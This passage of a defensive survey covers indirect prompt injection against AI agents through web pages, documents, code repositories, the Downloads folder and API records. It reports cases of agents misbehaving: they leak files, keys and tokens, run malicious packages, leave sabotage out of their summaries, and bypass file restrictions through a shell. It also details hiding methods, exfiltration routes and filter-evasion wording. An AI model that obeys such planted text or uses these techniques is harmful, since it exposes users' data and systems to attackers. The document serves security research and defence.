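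Palo Alto Networks lists 12 more cases, including a fake betting site, a forced purchase of running shoes and a spa that wanted only good reviews. It rates each case by what its author intended, because it can rarely tell whether an attack worked. A comment reading "delete your database" therefore counts as critical even if no agent acted on it. Among all the cases the company detected, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

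These collections overlap, so their counts should not be added together. The $5,000 PayPal page is in both Sewani's list and Palo Alto Networks' list, and an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times is in both Palo Alto Networks' list and the study by Khodayari and colleagues. All four sources show that people plant instructions on web pages, but none documents an agent that carried out a harmful one for a real user.

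### What a phrase search misses

Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari and colleagues all began by searching for known phrases. This takes little enough computing to run on a billion pages, but it finds only attacks worded in the expected way, so Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. They report that 99% of their instances try to replace the model's task directly, but that figure partly reflects the search, since most of the phrases they looked for were ones that do this.

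An attacker can evade a text search for suspicious phrases without changing what the model understands. One example that Palo Alto Networks found put invisible characters between letters and replaced some letters with identical-looking Cyrillic or Greek ones. It also split a command across several parts of the page, so that no single part contained the whole phrase. If a script assembles the message in the browser, the message is missing from the HTML that the server sends, but an agent that runs no scripts won't see it either.

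Rewording is even simpler, and it gets past many defences, as He and colleagues showed. The payment page that Zscaler found contained a message that a missing licence key was causing an error. That message sounds like ordinary documentation and needs none of the usual phrases.

A phrase search can't detect false facts. To spot the invented hotel award or SPLX's inflated résumé, a researcher would have to check whether the claims are true, and no one can do that for a billion pages. Hidden false facts also worked better than hidden instructions in SearchGEO, so the surveys probably miss the more effective kind of text.

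A phrase search also catches harmless pages. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches for this reason. Palo Alto Networks' own article opens with a notice that AI agents should treat its examples as educational and not follow them, so a filter that removed every page with instructions for AI would remove that article too.

### Reading what a visitor would see

The most direct defence against hidden text is to give the model only what a person would see, by rendering the page in a real browser and dropping anything off-screen, tiny or transparent. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of their instances were invisible to visitors, and they suggest using invisibility as a warning sign.

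Rendering a page takes more time and computing power than stripping its code. Legitimate sites also hide some text, such as labels for screen readers and menus that open when clicked. Attackers can also leave their text visible, which was already the most common method in Palo Alto Networks' data, at 37.8%. The fake betting site put its message in the page footer, where few visitors look.

Cloaking needs a different check, because a cloaked page may contain no hidden text. A security service can fetch the same address twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results, as Zychlinski recommends. He also suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors, but Fayolle and colleagues found that current disguises often backfire. Disguise would also make agents harder for honest sites to recognise. ChatGPT Agent instead signs its requests,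 so honest sites can admit it, but a malicious site can also identify it at once.

Zychlinski's other proposal is to split the agent in two. One model with few permissions reads the page and fills in a fixed form. A second model, which never sees the page, plans the work using the form. The form would have no field for a planted order to hand over a secret key. The hotel's invented award would still get through if the form had a field for awards.

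## Files: uploads, shared drives, code repositories and downloads

Files in a user's own folder often contain text that someone else wrote, which is harder to notice there than on a web page. People save contracts that clients send them, copy other people's code and work in folders that their colleagues can edit. An agent that reads such a folder takes in other people's text along with the user's, and it can't tell from a file's location who wrote it.

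An outsider's file can arrive by four routes, none of which requires the attacker to break into the user's computer.

| Route | What the attacker must be able to do | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Send or publish a document that the user will want to read | The user gives it to the assistant |
| Shared drive | Share a file with the user, or edit one the user can already see | The assistant searches the drive |
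| Code repository or package | Publish or change code that the user copies or installs | A coding agent works in the folder |
| Downloads folder | Run a web page that the user or the user's agent visits | A coding agent starts in that folder |

### Text in documents that people do not see

A PDF stores each page as a list of drawing commands. Some set the font, size, colour and position, and others print strings of characters. A viewer carries out all of them, but a plain-text extractor mainly keeps the strings, as it does with a web page. An attacker therefore only has to print a string in a way that readers won't notice.

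In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) hid instructions in 9,774 PDFs to build a test set. They used tricks known from web pages, such as tiny or off-page letters, as well as the PDF format's invisible mode, in which the viewer draws nothing. *PhantomLint* (2025) covers further methods, such as a layer that the viewer keeps switched off and a font in which every character is blank. A tool can't treat all invisible text as an attack, because scanning software often adds it so that people can search a picture of a page. In a Word file, anyone can hide text with ordinary formatting by making the letters white and one point high.

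*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) compared common ways of reading a PDF. Every tool that extracted text directly from the file passed white and tiny letters to the model as normal text. A tool that read the text from a picture of the page did not pick them up. Converting pages to pictures is therefore a useful defence, though an attacker can also hide text in a picture. Willison (2026) describes a test in which Brave's researchers hid instructions in an image, in text too faint for people to see. The Comet browser read them from a screenshot and followed them.

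Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that most filters check PDFs too late, after text extraction has removed the colours and positions that would reveal hidden instructions. PromptGuard, an existing filter, missed many of these instructions when it had only the extracted text. The researchers' own detector also uses the PDF's drawing commands. It classified 95.9% of files correctly in a set of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and a harmless counterpart for each. They generated all these files, and they don't claim that the detector would do as well on real documents. Another of their models, which used only the words, got a perfect score but failed their checks for shortcuts, so a high score on generated files can mean very little.

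A search for suspicious words is as easy to evade in files as on web pages. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested instructions hidden in scientific papers and aimed at reviewers who have a chatbot read the papers for them. When the researchers split up the suspicious words and substituted look-alike letters, the instructions still worked on GPT-4o in 79% of trials.

### AgentFlayer: a summary that searches the user's drive

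In 2025 the security company Zenity demonstrated what a hidden instruction can do when the assistant also has access to private files. ChatGPT had a new feature called Connectors, which let it search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack in this order:

1. The attacker adds instructions to an ordinary-looking document in white letters one pixel high.
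2. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.
3. The hidden text imitates the end of the document and then continues as if the user were speaking. It calls the request for a summary a mistake and tells a story about a developer who urgently needs some API keys.
4. ChatGPT searches the victim's Google Drive and finds the keys.
5. ChatGPT ends its answer with an image whose web address contains the keys. To show the image, the victim's browser requests that address, and the attacker reads the keys in the server's log.

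Step 5 failed at first because OpenAI already checked an image's address before displaying it, and the check rejected the researchers' server. They moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service, which the check accepted. Azure can log the full address of every request, including the part with the keys, so the attack then worked. Zenity's account doesn't mention a later fix.

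Zenity's researchers wrote their planted command entirely in the user's voice. Ye and colleagues later found that planted commands work best when they sound like the user.

Accounts differ on what the victim has to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that sharing the document with the victim was enough. In Zenity's own walkthrough, the victim uploads the file and asks about it, and "0-click" means only that nothing more is needed after that. A shared file could plausibly reach ChatGPT without an upload if the user asked a question and the Drive search returned that file, but the walkthrough doesn't show this. Zenity also warns that insiders could plant text in many documents their colleagues already trust. Blocking sharing from outside the company would not stop them.

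### Claude Cowork: a Word file that posed as a skill

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an assistant that works on files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how one document could make Cowork leak those files. In the demonstration, the user connects a folder of confidential property records and uploads a skill found online. Skills are normally plain text files, but this one was a Word document that looked like a skill someone had edited in Word. The Word format let PromptArmor hide text in white one-point letters with almost no space between the lines.

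When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, the hidden text contained instructions for Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's API key. The file therefore went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork never asked the user for approval. It ran its commands in a virtual machine that blocked most of the internet but allowed access to Anthropic's service.

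PromptArmor carried this out with Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, the larger Opus 4.5 sent customer records to an attacker's account after reading a malicious integration guide. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic warned Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, but that is hard to do when they can't see the hidden text.

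In both attacks, the stolen data left through a service that the defenders trusted. A list of permitted addresses that includes Azure or Anthropic usually allows traffic to the attacker's account as well as the user's. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a related weakness. As Willison explains, it could e-mail the user's own inbox without approval, and when the user opened a message, images in it could send data to an attacker. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a high success rate for this attack, even with Claude Opus 4.7. All of these attacks were demonstrations by security researchers, with no real victims reported.

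### Files that agents read and files that agents obey

A code repository is a project's folder of files, often copied from GitHub. Some of its files only give an agent information, while others control what it does.

| File | Purpose | What the agent's software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| README, code comments | Explain the project to people | Gives them to the model as text when the task calls for them |
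| AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, rules files | Tell coding agents how to work on the project | Loads them at the start as instructions |
| Settings files such as `.mcp.json` | Configure the agent or the code editor | Applies them directly, which can start a program before the model decides anything |

An attacker who poisons a README has to get the model to treat a harmful step as part of the task. This is easier with AGENTS.md, because the agent's developers want the model to follow that file. Prompt Security's *When Your Repo Starts Talking* points out that the format doesn't separate documentation from privileged instructions. A poisoned settings file may cause harm without involving the model.

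### README files

The table's distinction between reading and obeying is less clear for a README, because an agent that installs a project has to follow the README's installation steps. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real READMEs and added a step that was presented as routine set-up but sent a private file to an outside server. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, sent the file in up to 85% of trials.

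The wording and position of the hidden instructions affected how often they worked. Direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time, and steps placed two links away from the README succeeded about 91% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026). Kao and colleagues suggest that agents should follow at most one link, but their own results give little support for that limit. In a smaller test of seven kinds of theft or deletion, a command one link away worked at least as often as one in the README itself for every kind, although each figure comes from only seven trials.

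People did no better at noticing the added steps. Fifteen participants read three READMEs each, and none identified a planted instruction. The researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity and had not mentioned security, but developers probably read READMEs in a similar way.

Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, but documentation can also mislead current agents. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack on Claude Code and Codex, tested with models including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers added a short note to the README of a copied Python library, recommending that contributors run a security script before submitting changes. The script started a disguised malicious program. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, the agent found the note, inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it. The attack needed an optional mode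 in which the agent approves most of its own commands. In some runs, the newer models noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code and ran it anyway, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026). AI Now gives no success rate, so it's unclear how reliably the attack works.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports how often coding agents carried out attacks planted in repositories. When the attack was in a test file and the agent was asked to run the project's tests, Codex with GPT-5.4 carried it out in 51.3% of runs and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in 12.5%. OpenCode, another coding agent, had a rate of 11.8% with the same GPT-5.4, so the software around the model seems to matter a great deal. Codex's rate fell to 5.0% when it was asked to fix a bug instead of running the tests.

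The user's wording affected how often an agent raised an alert. When setting up a project's environment, Claude Code raised one in 38.9% of runs with the standard request, but in about 14% when the request was vague, terse or full of typos.

Real attacks through READMEs seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred projects for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. They found such text aimed at AI in 107 repositories, but only four cases were attacks. They also found 43 attacks in issues and comments, which any stranger can post, whereas a README attack normally needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users.

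In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an undisclosed instruction telling AI agents to delete the jqwik tests and code. According to AI Now, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their count would miss a visible, polite suggestion like the one in AI Now's README.

### Instruction and settings files

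*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) measured attacks through rules files, which tell an AI code editor how to work on a project. When the editor Cursor ran without needing approval for each step, the attacks succeeded in 66.9–84.1% of cases, depending on the kind of project.

An attacker's instruction file can also appear after the developer has checked the folder. NVIDIA's security team demonstrated this with a malicious Go library in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. During installation, the library checked for signs that it was running inside Codex. If it found them, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of the agent's summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk because a malicious library can already run code on the machine. It can, but the instruction file also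 let the attacker change the code the agent wrote and the summary a human reviewer would read.

Settings files are more dangerous because software acts on them directly. ETN's Finnish report *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. A line in the project settings could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, and another file could start a malicious MCP server without a warning. Anthropic has since fixed both.

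Criminals have used this route too. Google Cloud describes a Cursor settings file that made the editor download and run code when someone opened the project. Google linked the file to a hacking group it tracks. The file was in a folder named "coding-challenge", which suggests it was bait for programmers taking a job test. The malware scanners on VirusTotal, a file-checking service, missed it for several days.

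ETN also reports a case that shows how strongly an instruction file can influence an agent, although the attacker was the agent's own user. Claude at first refused requests from an intruder who broke into nine Mexican government agencies. The intruder then put penetration-testing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, and Claude adopted them in every later session.

### A file in the Downloads folder

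In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, stopped a customer's agent from installing a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* explains that a web page can save a file there without a click and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. The file does no harm until an agent starts in the folder and follows the instructions in it.

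Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever built a web page that delivers such a file, which proves that the route works but not that the attacker used it. The delivery is easier to notice than Forever suggests. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking but show a download notice, and that Brave asks first.

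Forever then ran the attacker's file through Codex, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the package. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its settings and then installed the package, whatever task the user had given it. The file is 13 KB of ordinary-sounding engineering advice, and its length helps the attack because Codex refuses a short request to install the package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command runs again in every later Codex session, in any folder.

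Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a new file that presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests, and the stolen token was enough to take over the account.

Forever says that about half of its customers have run a coding agent in Downloads. These customers are organisations, so one employee may be enough for a customer to be counted, and the figure is weak evidence of how often people do this. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times among Forever's customers. Forever sells protection against this kind of attack, and David could not check its numbers independently.

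The company's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers intended. They compare the agent to a browser that displays a phishing page. In its reply to NVIDIA, OpenAI similarly argued that the real fault lies elsewhere.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic has shipped three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, so at least one company treats some instructions in a stranger's file as its own problem. Brave's prompt shows that browsers could also block part of the route. Codex already ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it doesn't trust, and OpenAI could decide never to trust Downloads. That would be a design change rather than a bug fix, but it would protect users just as well.

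### What stops a planted file

Removing invisible text takes little work and helps a great deal against the attacks people use now. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from issues and comments against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers stripped out HTML comments, which GitHub never displays. A scanner should also remove Unicode tag characters, which can spell out a whole message invisibly. GitHub's MCP server already does some of this filtering, but an agent reading a copied repository from the user's disk bypasses it.

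Visible text is much harder to filter. Kao and colleagues tried 12 rule-based scanners and 6 language models on their READMEs, and none was reliable without raising too many false alarms. Installation guides are full of commands and file paths, so rules that look for them also flag harmless files. AI Now asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the altered library contained planted instructions, and both missed them.

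Some agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before applying the files in it. Claude Code shows such a prompt for settings files, but a README doesn't trigger it. The user also approves the folder as a whole, and its contents can change later. Codex treats Downloads as trusted once the user has worked there, and any website can then add a file to it. NVIDIA's malicious library similarly wrote its AGENTS.md during set-up, after the developer had chosen the project. An agent could instead remember the exact contents of each instruction file the user has approved and ask again when one changes or a new one appears. NVIDIA recommends monitoring these files for unexpected changes and pinning each library to an exact version.

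Limiting what the agent can reach helps even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. In tests by Kao and colleagues, the OpenDevin agent found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The limits have to cover every tool, however. Willison recounts that Google's coding tool Antigravity would not open files the developer had listed as off limits, but its model found that it could read them with a shell command.

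Willison says that data theft requires private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, and that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three. He thinks the way out is usually the easiest to remove, but AgentFlayer and the Cowork attack both sent data out through an approved service. For documents from strangers, it may be simpler to remove the private data by opening the documents in a session with no connected drive and no other files. An assistant that only has to summarise a contract doesn't need to see the rest of the user's folder.

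## Messages and records returned by APIs

An agent can fetch records from a help desk, mailbox or database through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. These records often mix the service's own values with text that customers, colleagues and strangers typed. The user may have good reason to trust the company that runs the API, but that company didn't write most of the text it stores.

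### Who wrote each field

Suppose a developer asks an agent to deal with the newest support ticket, and the help desk's API returns this invented record:

```json
{
  "id": 48213,
  "created_at": "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z",
  "created_by": "email-import",
  "status": "open",
  "priority": "high",
  "requester_name": "Dana Reyes",
  "requester_email": "dana@example.com",
  "subject": "URGENT: export fails",
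  "comments": [
    {"author": "Dana Reyes", "body": "The export stops at 90%."},
    {"author": "Lee (staff)", "body": "Can someone check? Dana wrote: 'The export stops at 90%.'"}
  ]
}
```

| Field | Who decides what it contains | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, `created_at` | The service | Nothing |
| `created_by` | The service, which names its import program and not the sender | Hide behind an internal-looking name |
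| `status` | Staff, from a fixed list | Nothing |
| `priority` | A rule that looks for words such as "urgent" in the subject | Raise it |
| `requester_name`, `subject` | The sender | Type any short text |
| `requester_email` | The sender, although the mail system may check the domain | Choose a misleading address |
| Dana's comment | The sender | Type any text |
| Lee's comment | An employee, who has quoted the sender | Get words repeated under an employee's name |

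The `priority` and `created_by` fields are easy to misjudge because the service fills in both. A stranger can still raise the priority, and `created_by` shows the import program's name, which hides that the ticket came from outside. Filtering by author won't catch the customer's sentence in Lee's comment, because it appears under a staff name.

The model receives all of this as one run of text. A cautious rule is to trust the whole reply $R$ only as far as its least trusted field $f$:

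$$\text{trust}(R) = \min_{f \in R}\ \text{trust}(\text{whoever can write } f)$$

By this rule the ticket deserves the same trust as an e-mail from a stranger, however reliable the help desk is.

### How much access the attacker needs

| What the attacker needs | Where the text goes |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the general public can't get | E-mail, public code issues, web forms, product listings, error reports |
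| An ordinary account in a shared space | Group chat, comments on shared projects, calendar invitations |
| A role inside the organisation | Staff notes, internal tickets, descriptions of groups and projects |

The boundaries between rows are loose. Posting a public issue or listing a product usually requires an account, but anyone can sign up for one. Many calendars accept invitations from outside, so the attacker may need only the victim's e-mail address. Databases and logs don't fit in a single row because their text comes from whoever caused the entry. For example, a customer table contains names that customers typed, and a web server's log normally records the browser name each visitor sent.

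Attackers can plant instructions in a company's records through a public web form. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a 2025 test by Noma Security of Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which turns entries in a form on a company's website into sales leads. The researchers put instructions in a lead, and when an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent about it, the agent put other leads' e-mail addresses in an image URL. Salesforce still allowed images from a domain whose registration had lapsed, so the researchers registered the domain and received the data. Salesforce then corrected its list of permitted domains and stopped the agent from linking to untrusted ones.

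### EchoLeak: one e-mail to a Copilot user

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, discovered it in January 2025 and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail, from any address.

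Before it answers a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts the best matches in its context. The e-mail therefore had to turn up in that search. Ravia assumed, without being able to check, that the search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between a question $q$ and a passage $c$ is

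$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Such systems cut long messages into passages and rank each one separately. An e-mail with $n$ passages gets into the context if its best passage is similar enough:

$$\max_{1 \le i \le n} \cos(q, c_i) \ \ge\ \tau_q$$

where $\tau_q$ is the similarity of the weakest passage that the search still returns. An attacker who covers many subjects makes the left-hand side large for many different questions.

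Aim Labs did this with one long e-mail. Each part began with a heading on a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. The researchers also considered scrambling a few characters in each copy to make the copies' embeddings differ more. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, this reduced the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, less than the similarity between two unrelated phrases. They didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they relied on the headings alone. Ravia says these were enough to make Copilot retrieve the e-mail for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

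The e-mail addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. It asked for the most sensitive information in the context. It also told the "recipient" not to mention the e-mail, supposedly for compliance reasons, so that Copilot's answer wouldn't cite it. Copilot put the secret into the web address of an image, using a link format that its link filter missed. The user's browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other pages on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted Aim's server with the secret in the address.

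The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved for the question. Aim calls it a zero-click attack, although the employee still had to ask Copilot something close to one of the headings, which is ordinary use.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before publication. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no sign of real attacks. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content.

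*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack in which a phishing e-mail made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak, a later attack on Copilot, needed no click. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in production use, which is too strong given the earlier attack.

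E-mail attacks on other assistants followed the same pattern but sent the data out by different routes. In ShadowLeak, an e-mail with visually hidden instructions told ChatGPT's Deep Research to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025. In January 2026 Willison wrote about Superhuman, an e-mail program whose assistant sent the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's Google Form when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. Superhuman has issued a fix. Researchers found both flaws, and there are no known victims.

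### A bug report that begins as an e-mail

Attackers already target coding agents through bug reports. Nakibly and Babo found 43 real attacks in GitHub issues and comments, although few seem likely to work on strong models. A company that keeps its bug reports private is not necessarily safer, because its tracker may accept text from another system.

Zenity Labs showed this in 2025 with Jira, which software teams use to track bugs, and Zendesk, a help desk. Companies often connect the two so that a customer's e-mail to Zendesk becomes a Jira ticket. An attacker can therefore put text into Jira by e-mailing the support address, without having a Jira account.

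Zenity's e-mail reported a fault and included what looked like a technical error value but was a set of instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. When a developer asked the code editor Cursor to look at the ticket, the Jira MCP server returned it and Cursor decoded the string. The decoded text said that a "rotten apple" in the code was causing the fault, described the apple in a way that fits a login token, and asked Cursor to check it on a website. It didn't mention keys or passwords, since models often refuse to steal those. It also told Cursor to report only a timeout that had since been fixed. At least some of the time, Cursor found a token in the developer's project and sent it to the site.

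The agent could reach everything in the project's folder, including any secrets the developer kept there. The attack was a demonstration, and Cursor didn't patch anything in response. It called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers that read trusted content. Willison points out that this is hard because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. A developer who followed Cursor's advice might well have approved Jira, because a ticket list doesn't show that the public can write to it.

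### Support tickets in a database

The security company General Analysis imagined a similar attack on Supabase, a database service, in which the agent has far more rights than the person who wrote the record. A developer asks Cursor for the latest support tickets, and one ticket contains a message telling the AI to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the agent could do both through the Supabase MCP server. The attacker would then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

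Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* separates three sets of access rights. The attacker used a public form and could only create their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables, so a support worker fooled by the attacker's message couldn't have leaked the tokens. The agent connected with a special key that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide who may see which rows.

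Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that no customer has reported a leak through MCP and that the server doesn't bypass row-level security. The second claim is correct only in a narrow sense, because the rules stayed on but didn't apply to the key the agent used.

Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested this on weaker models. It had also experimented with a model that looks for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without removing it. Supabase now tells developers never to connect an agent to production data, and its current documentation recommends read-only mode by default. That mode would have blocked the last step of this attack, because the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. The agent can still read them in that mode, and another connected tool could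 send them out.

### Forged error reports

A website can send an error report to its owner when something breaks in a visitor's browser. Sentry, a widely used service for collecting these reports, identifies the website by a key in the page's code. Every visitor's browser needs the key, so it can't be secret, and anyone who copies it can submit reports.

On 3 June 2026 the software company Nutrient found forged reports among its production alerts. Nutrient's *Emerging threats* describes what the sender had put in each field:

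- The **message** claimed that a Sentry feature had the wrong settings. It had a "Resolution" section with a command to run, and a made-up record of an earlier run that was supposedly out of date.
- The **tags**, which normally hold short labels such as a browser version, imitated permissions. They stated that the reader could run the command, and that there was no need to search or change any code.
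- A **context field** repeated the instruction as a table. Sentry rejected this part, but its text still travelled with the report.

The command would have downloaded and run an npm package whose name differed by one letter from Sentry's own. The package copied all environment variables (settings that programs keep in memory, often including passwords and keys) and sent them to an outside server. It also checked which AI coding tool was present, such as Claude Code or Cursor. The engineer handling the alert asked his coding agent about the command, and the agent identified the name as a suspicious imitation and told him not to run it.

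Six days later, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) announced an attack of the same kind. Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, had found 2,388 organisations whose keys were exposed in this way, and it reported that more than 100 agents acted on its forged errors. The errors reached the agents through Sentry's MCP server when developers asked for help with unresolved faults. Tenet describes this as controlled testing, but also says that agents ran its code at real organisations. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives the figure as more than 100 companies. Neither article gives the number of agents that read a forged error and refused, so the attack success rate is unknown.

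It is unclear who sent the reports to Nutrient. The package's traffic was labelled as a security scan by Tenet, but Nutrient calls the label fake. OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), a public record of a related package that sent data to the same server, also calls it fake. However, Tenet was testing very similar attacks at about that time, and it reported its findings to Sentry on the day Nutrient noticed the alerts. The sender may have been a criminal using Tenet's name or Tenet itself. Either way, an outsider's instructions reached a real company's systems uninvited, so this channel is in use outside the laboratory.

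Sentry added a filter that blocks one specific string but, according to Forkast, declined to fix the underlying cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Sentry has a point, because a service that collects errors from browsers has to accept reports from anyone. Tenet also found that agents ran the command even when detailed prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Nutrient's agent refused, but a single refusal is not enough to rely on.

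### When the provider is the attacker

In all the cases so far, an honest service passed on text written by a stranger. But the party that supplies the record may also be the attacker. The study of sellers by Wang and colleagues tests a limited version of this, since the seller controls only its own product's text.

Each test gave a simulated user four requirements, some preferences and some past experience, and gave the assistant three products to choose from. Public records listed each product's features, limits, quality and cost. The researchers ran the same 144 cases twice in each environment, once with neutral text on the seller's product and once with the seller's directions. GPT-5 was the assistant, and each of six language models simulated the user. The table shows how often the user chose the seller's product.

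| Environment | What the assistant does | Neutral text | Seller's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Works alongside the user in simulated apps and can read the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | Speaks up only when a separate program decides that help is needed | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Remembers the user from earlier conversations | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The researchers then tested the directions separately, with GPT-5 playing both roles. In PARE, telling the assistant to keep the product in focus raised the seller's share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling it to connect the product to what it knew about the user raised the share to 79.9%. When the seller asked the assistant to offer further help instead of giving personal reasons, the share was only 34.0%, even though the assistant recommended the product in almost every case.

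Personal reasons made simulated users more likely to accept a proposal, but the reasons had to be correct. In a replay of 43 cases, the users accepted 55.8% of proposals without personal reasons, 90.7% of proposals with them, and none in which the product's set-up didn't match their needs.

The attack also worked over longer conversations about requests such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. Full agreement rose from 8% to 24%, which is only from two to six of 25 conversations. The assistant's replies changed more, supporting the provider's goal in 92% of conversations, up from 32%.

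Everything the text said about the product was true, but it was presented with false authority, as a routing decision by the platform in one version and as the user's saved preferences in another. A check on who may issue such instructions could have caught this. The researchers didn't test any defences, and real users might be harder to persuade than models.

Authentication doesn't help against this attack. A login or a digital signature can show that a reply came from a particular company and that nobody changed it on the way. Here the reply comes unchanged from the seller, so the signature would be valid. The seller has the right to publish the reply but not to give the user's assistant instructions, and a signature can't show whether the text contains any.

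Authentication also gives weak protection when the service is honest. If the help desk signs Dana's ticket, the signature proves only that the help desk sent the ticket number and her words. An agent that trusts signed replies would then trust her more than it should. Nutrient notes that signing error reports would require putting the key in the web page, where an attacker could copy it.

A company that runs the whole API could do more than the seller in this study. It would control every field, including prices, ratings and the order of the list, and it could change its answers depending on who was asking. It wouldn't need to plant instructions, because the agent asked for facts and has no other source for them. The user's main protection would be to compare its answers with an unrelated provider's.

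### Fewer fields, fixed formats and separate authors

The most reliable defence is for the tool not to return strangers' text when the task doesn't need it. For the invented support ticket, that depends on what the user has asked:

| Task | Fields the agent needs | Strangers' words in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count the open tickets | `status` | None |
| Find the oldest open ticket | `id`, `created_at`, `status` | None |
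| Send the ticket to the right team | The subject and Dana's comment, or a category chosen from a list | None, if a category is enough |
| Fix the fault | Dana's comment | All of her description |

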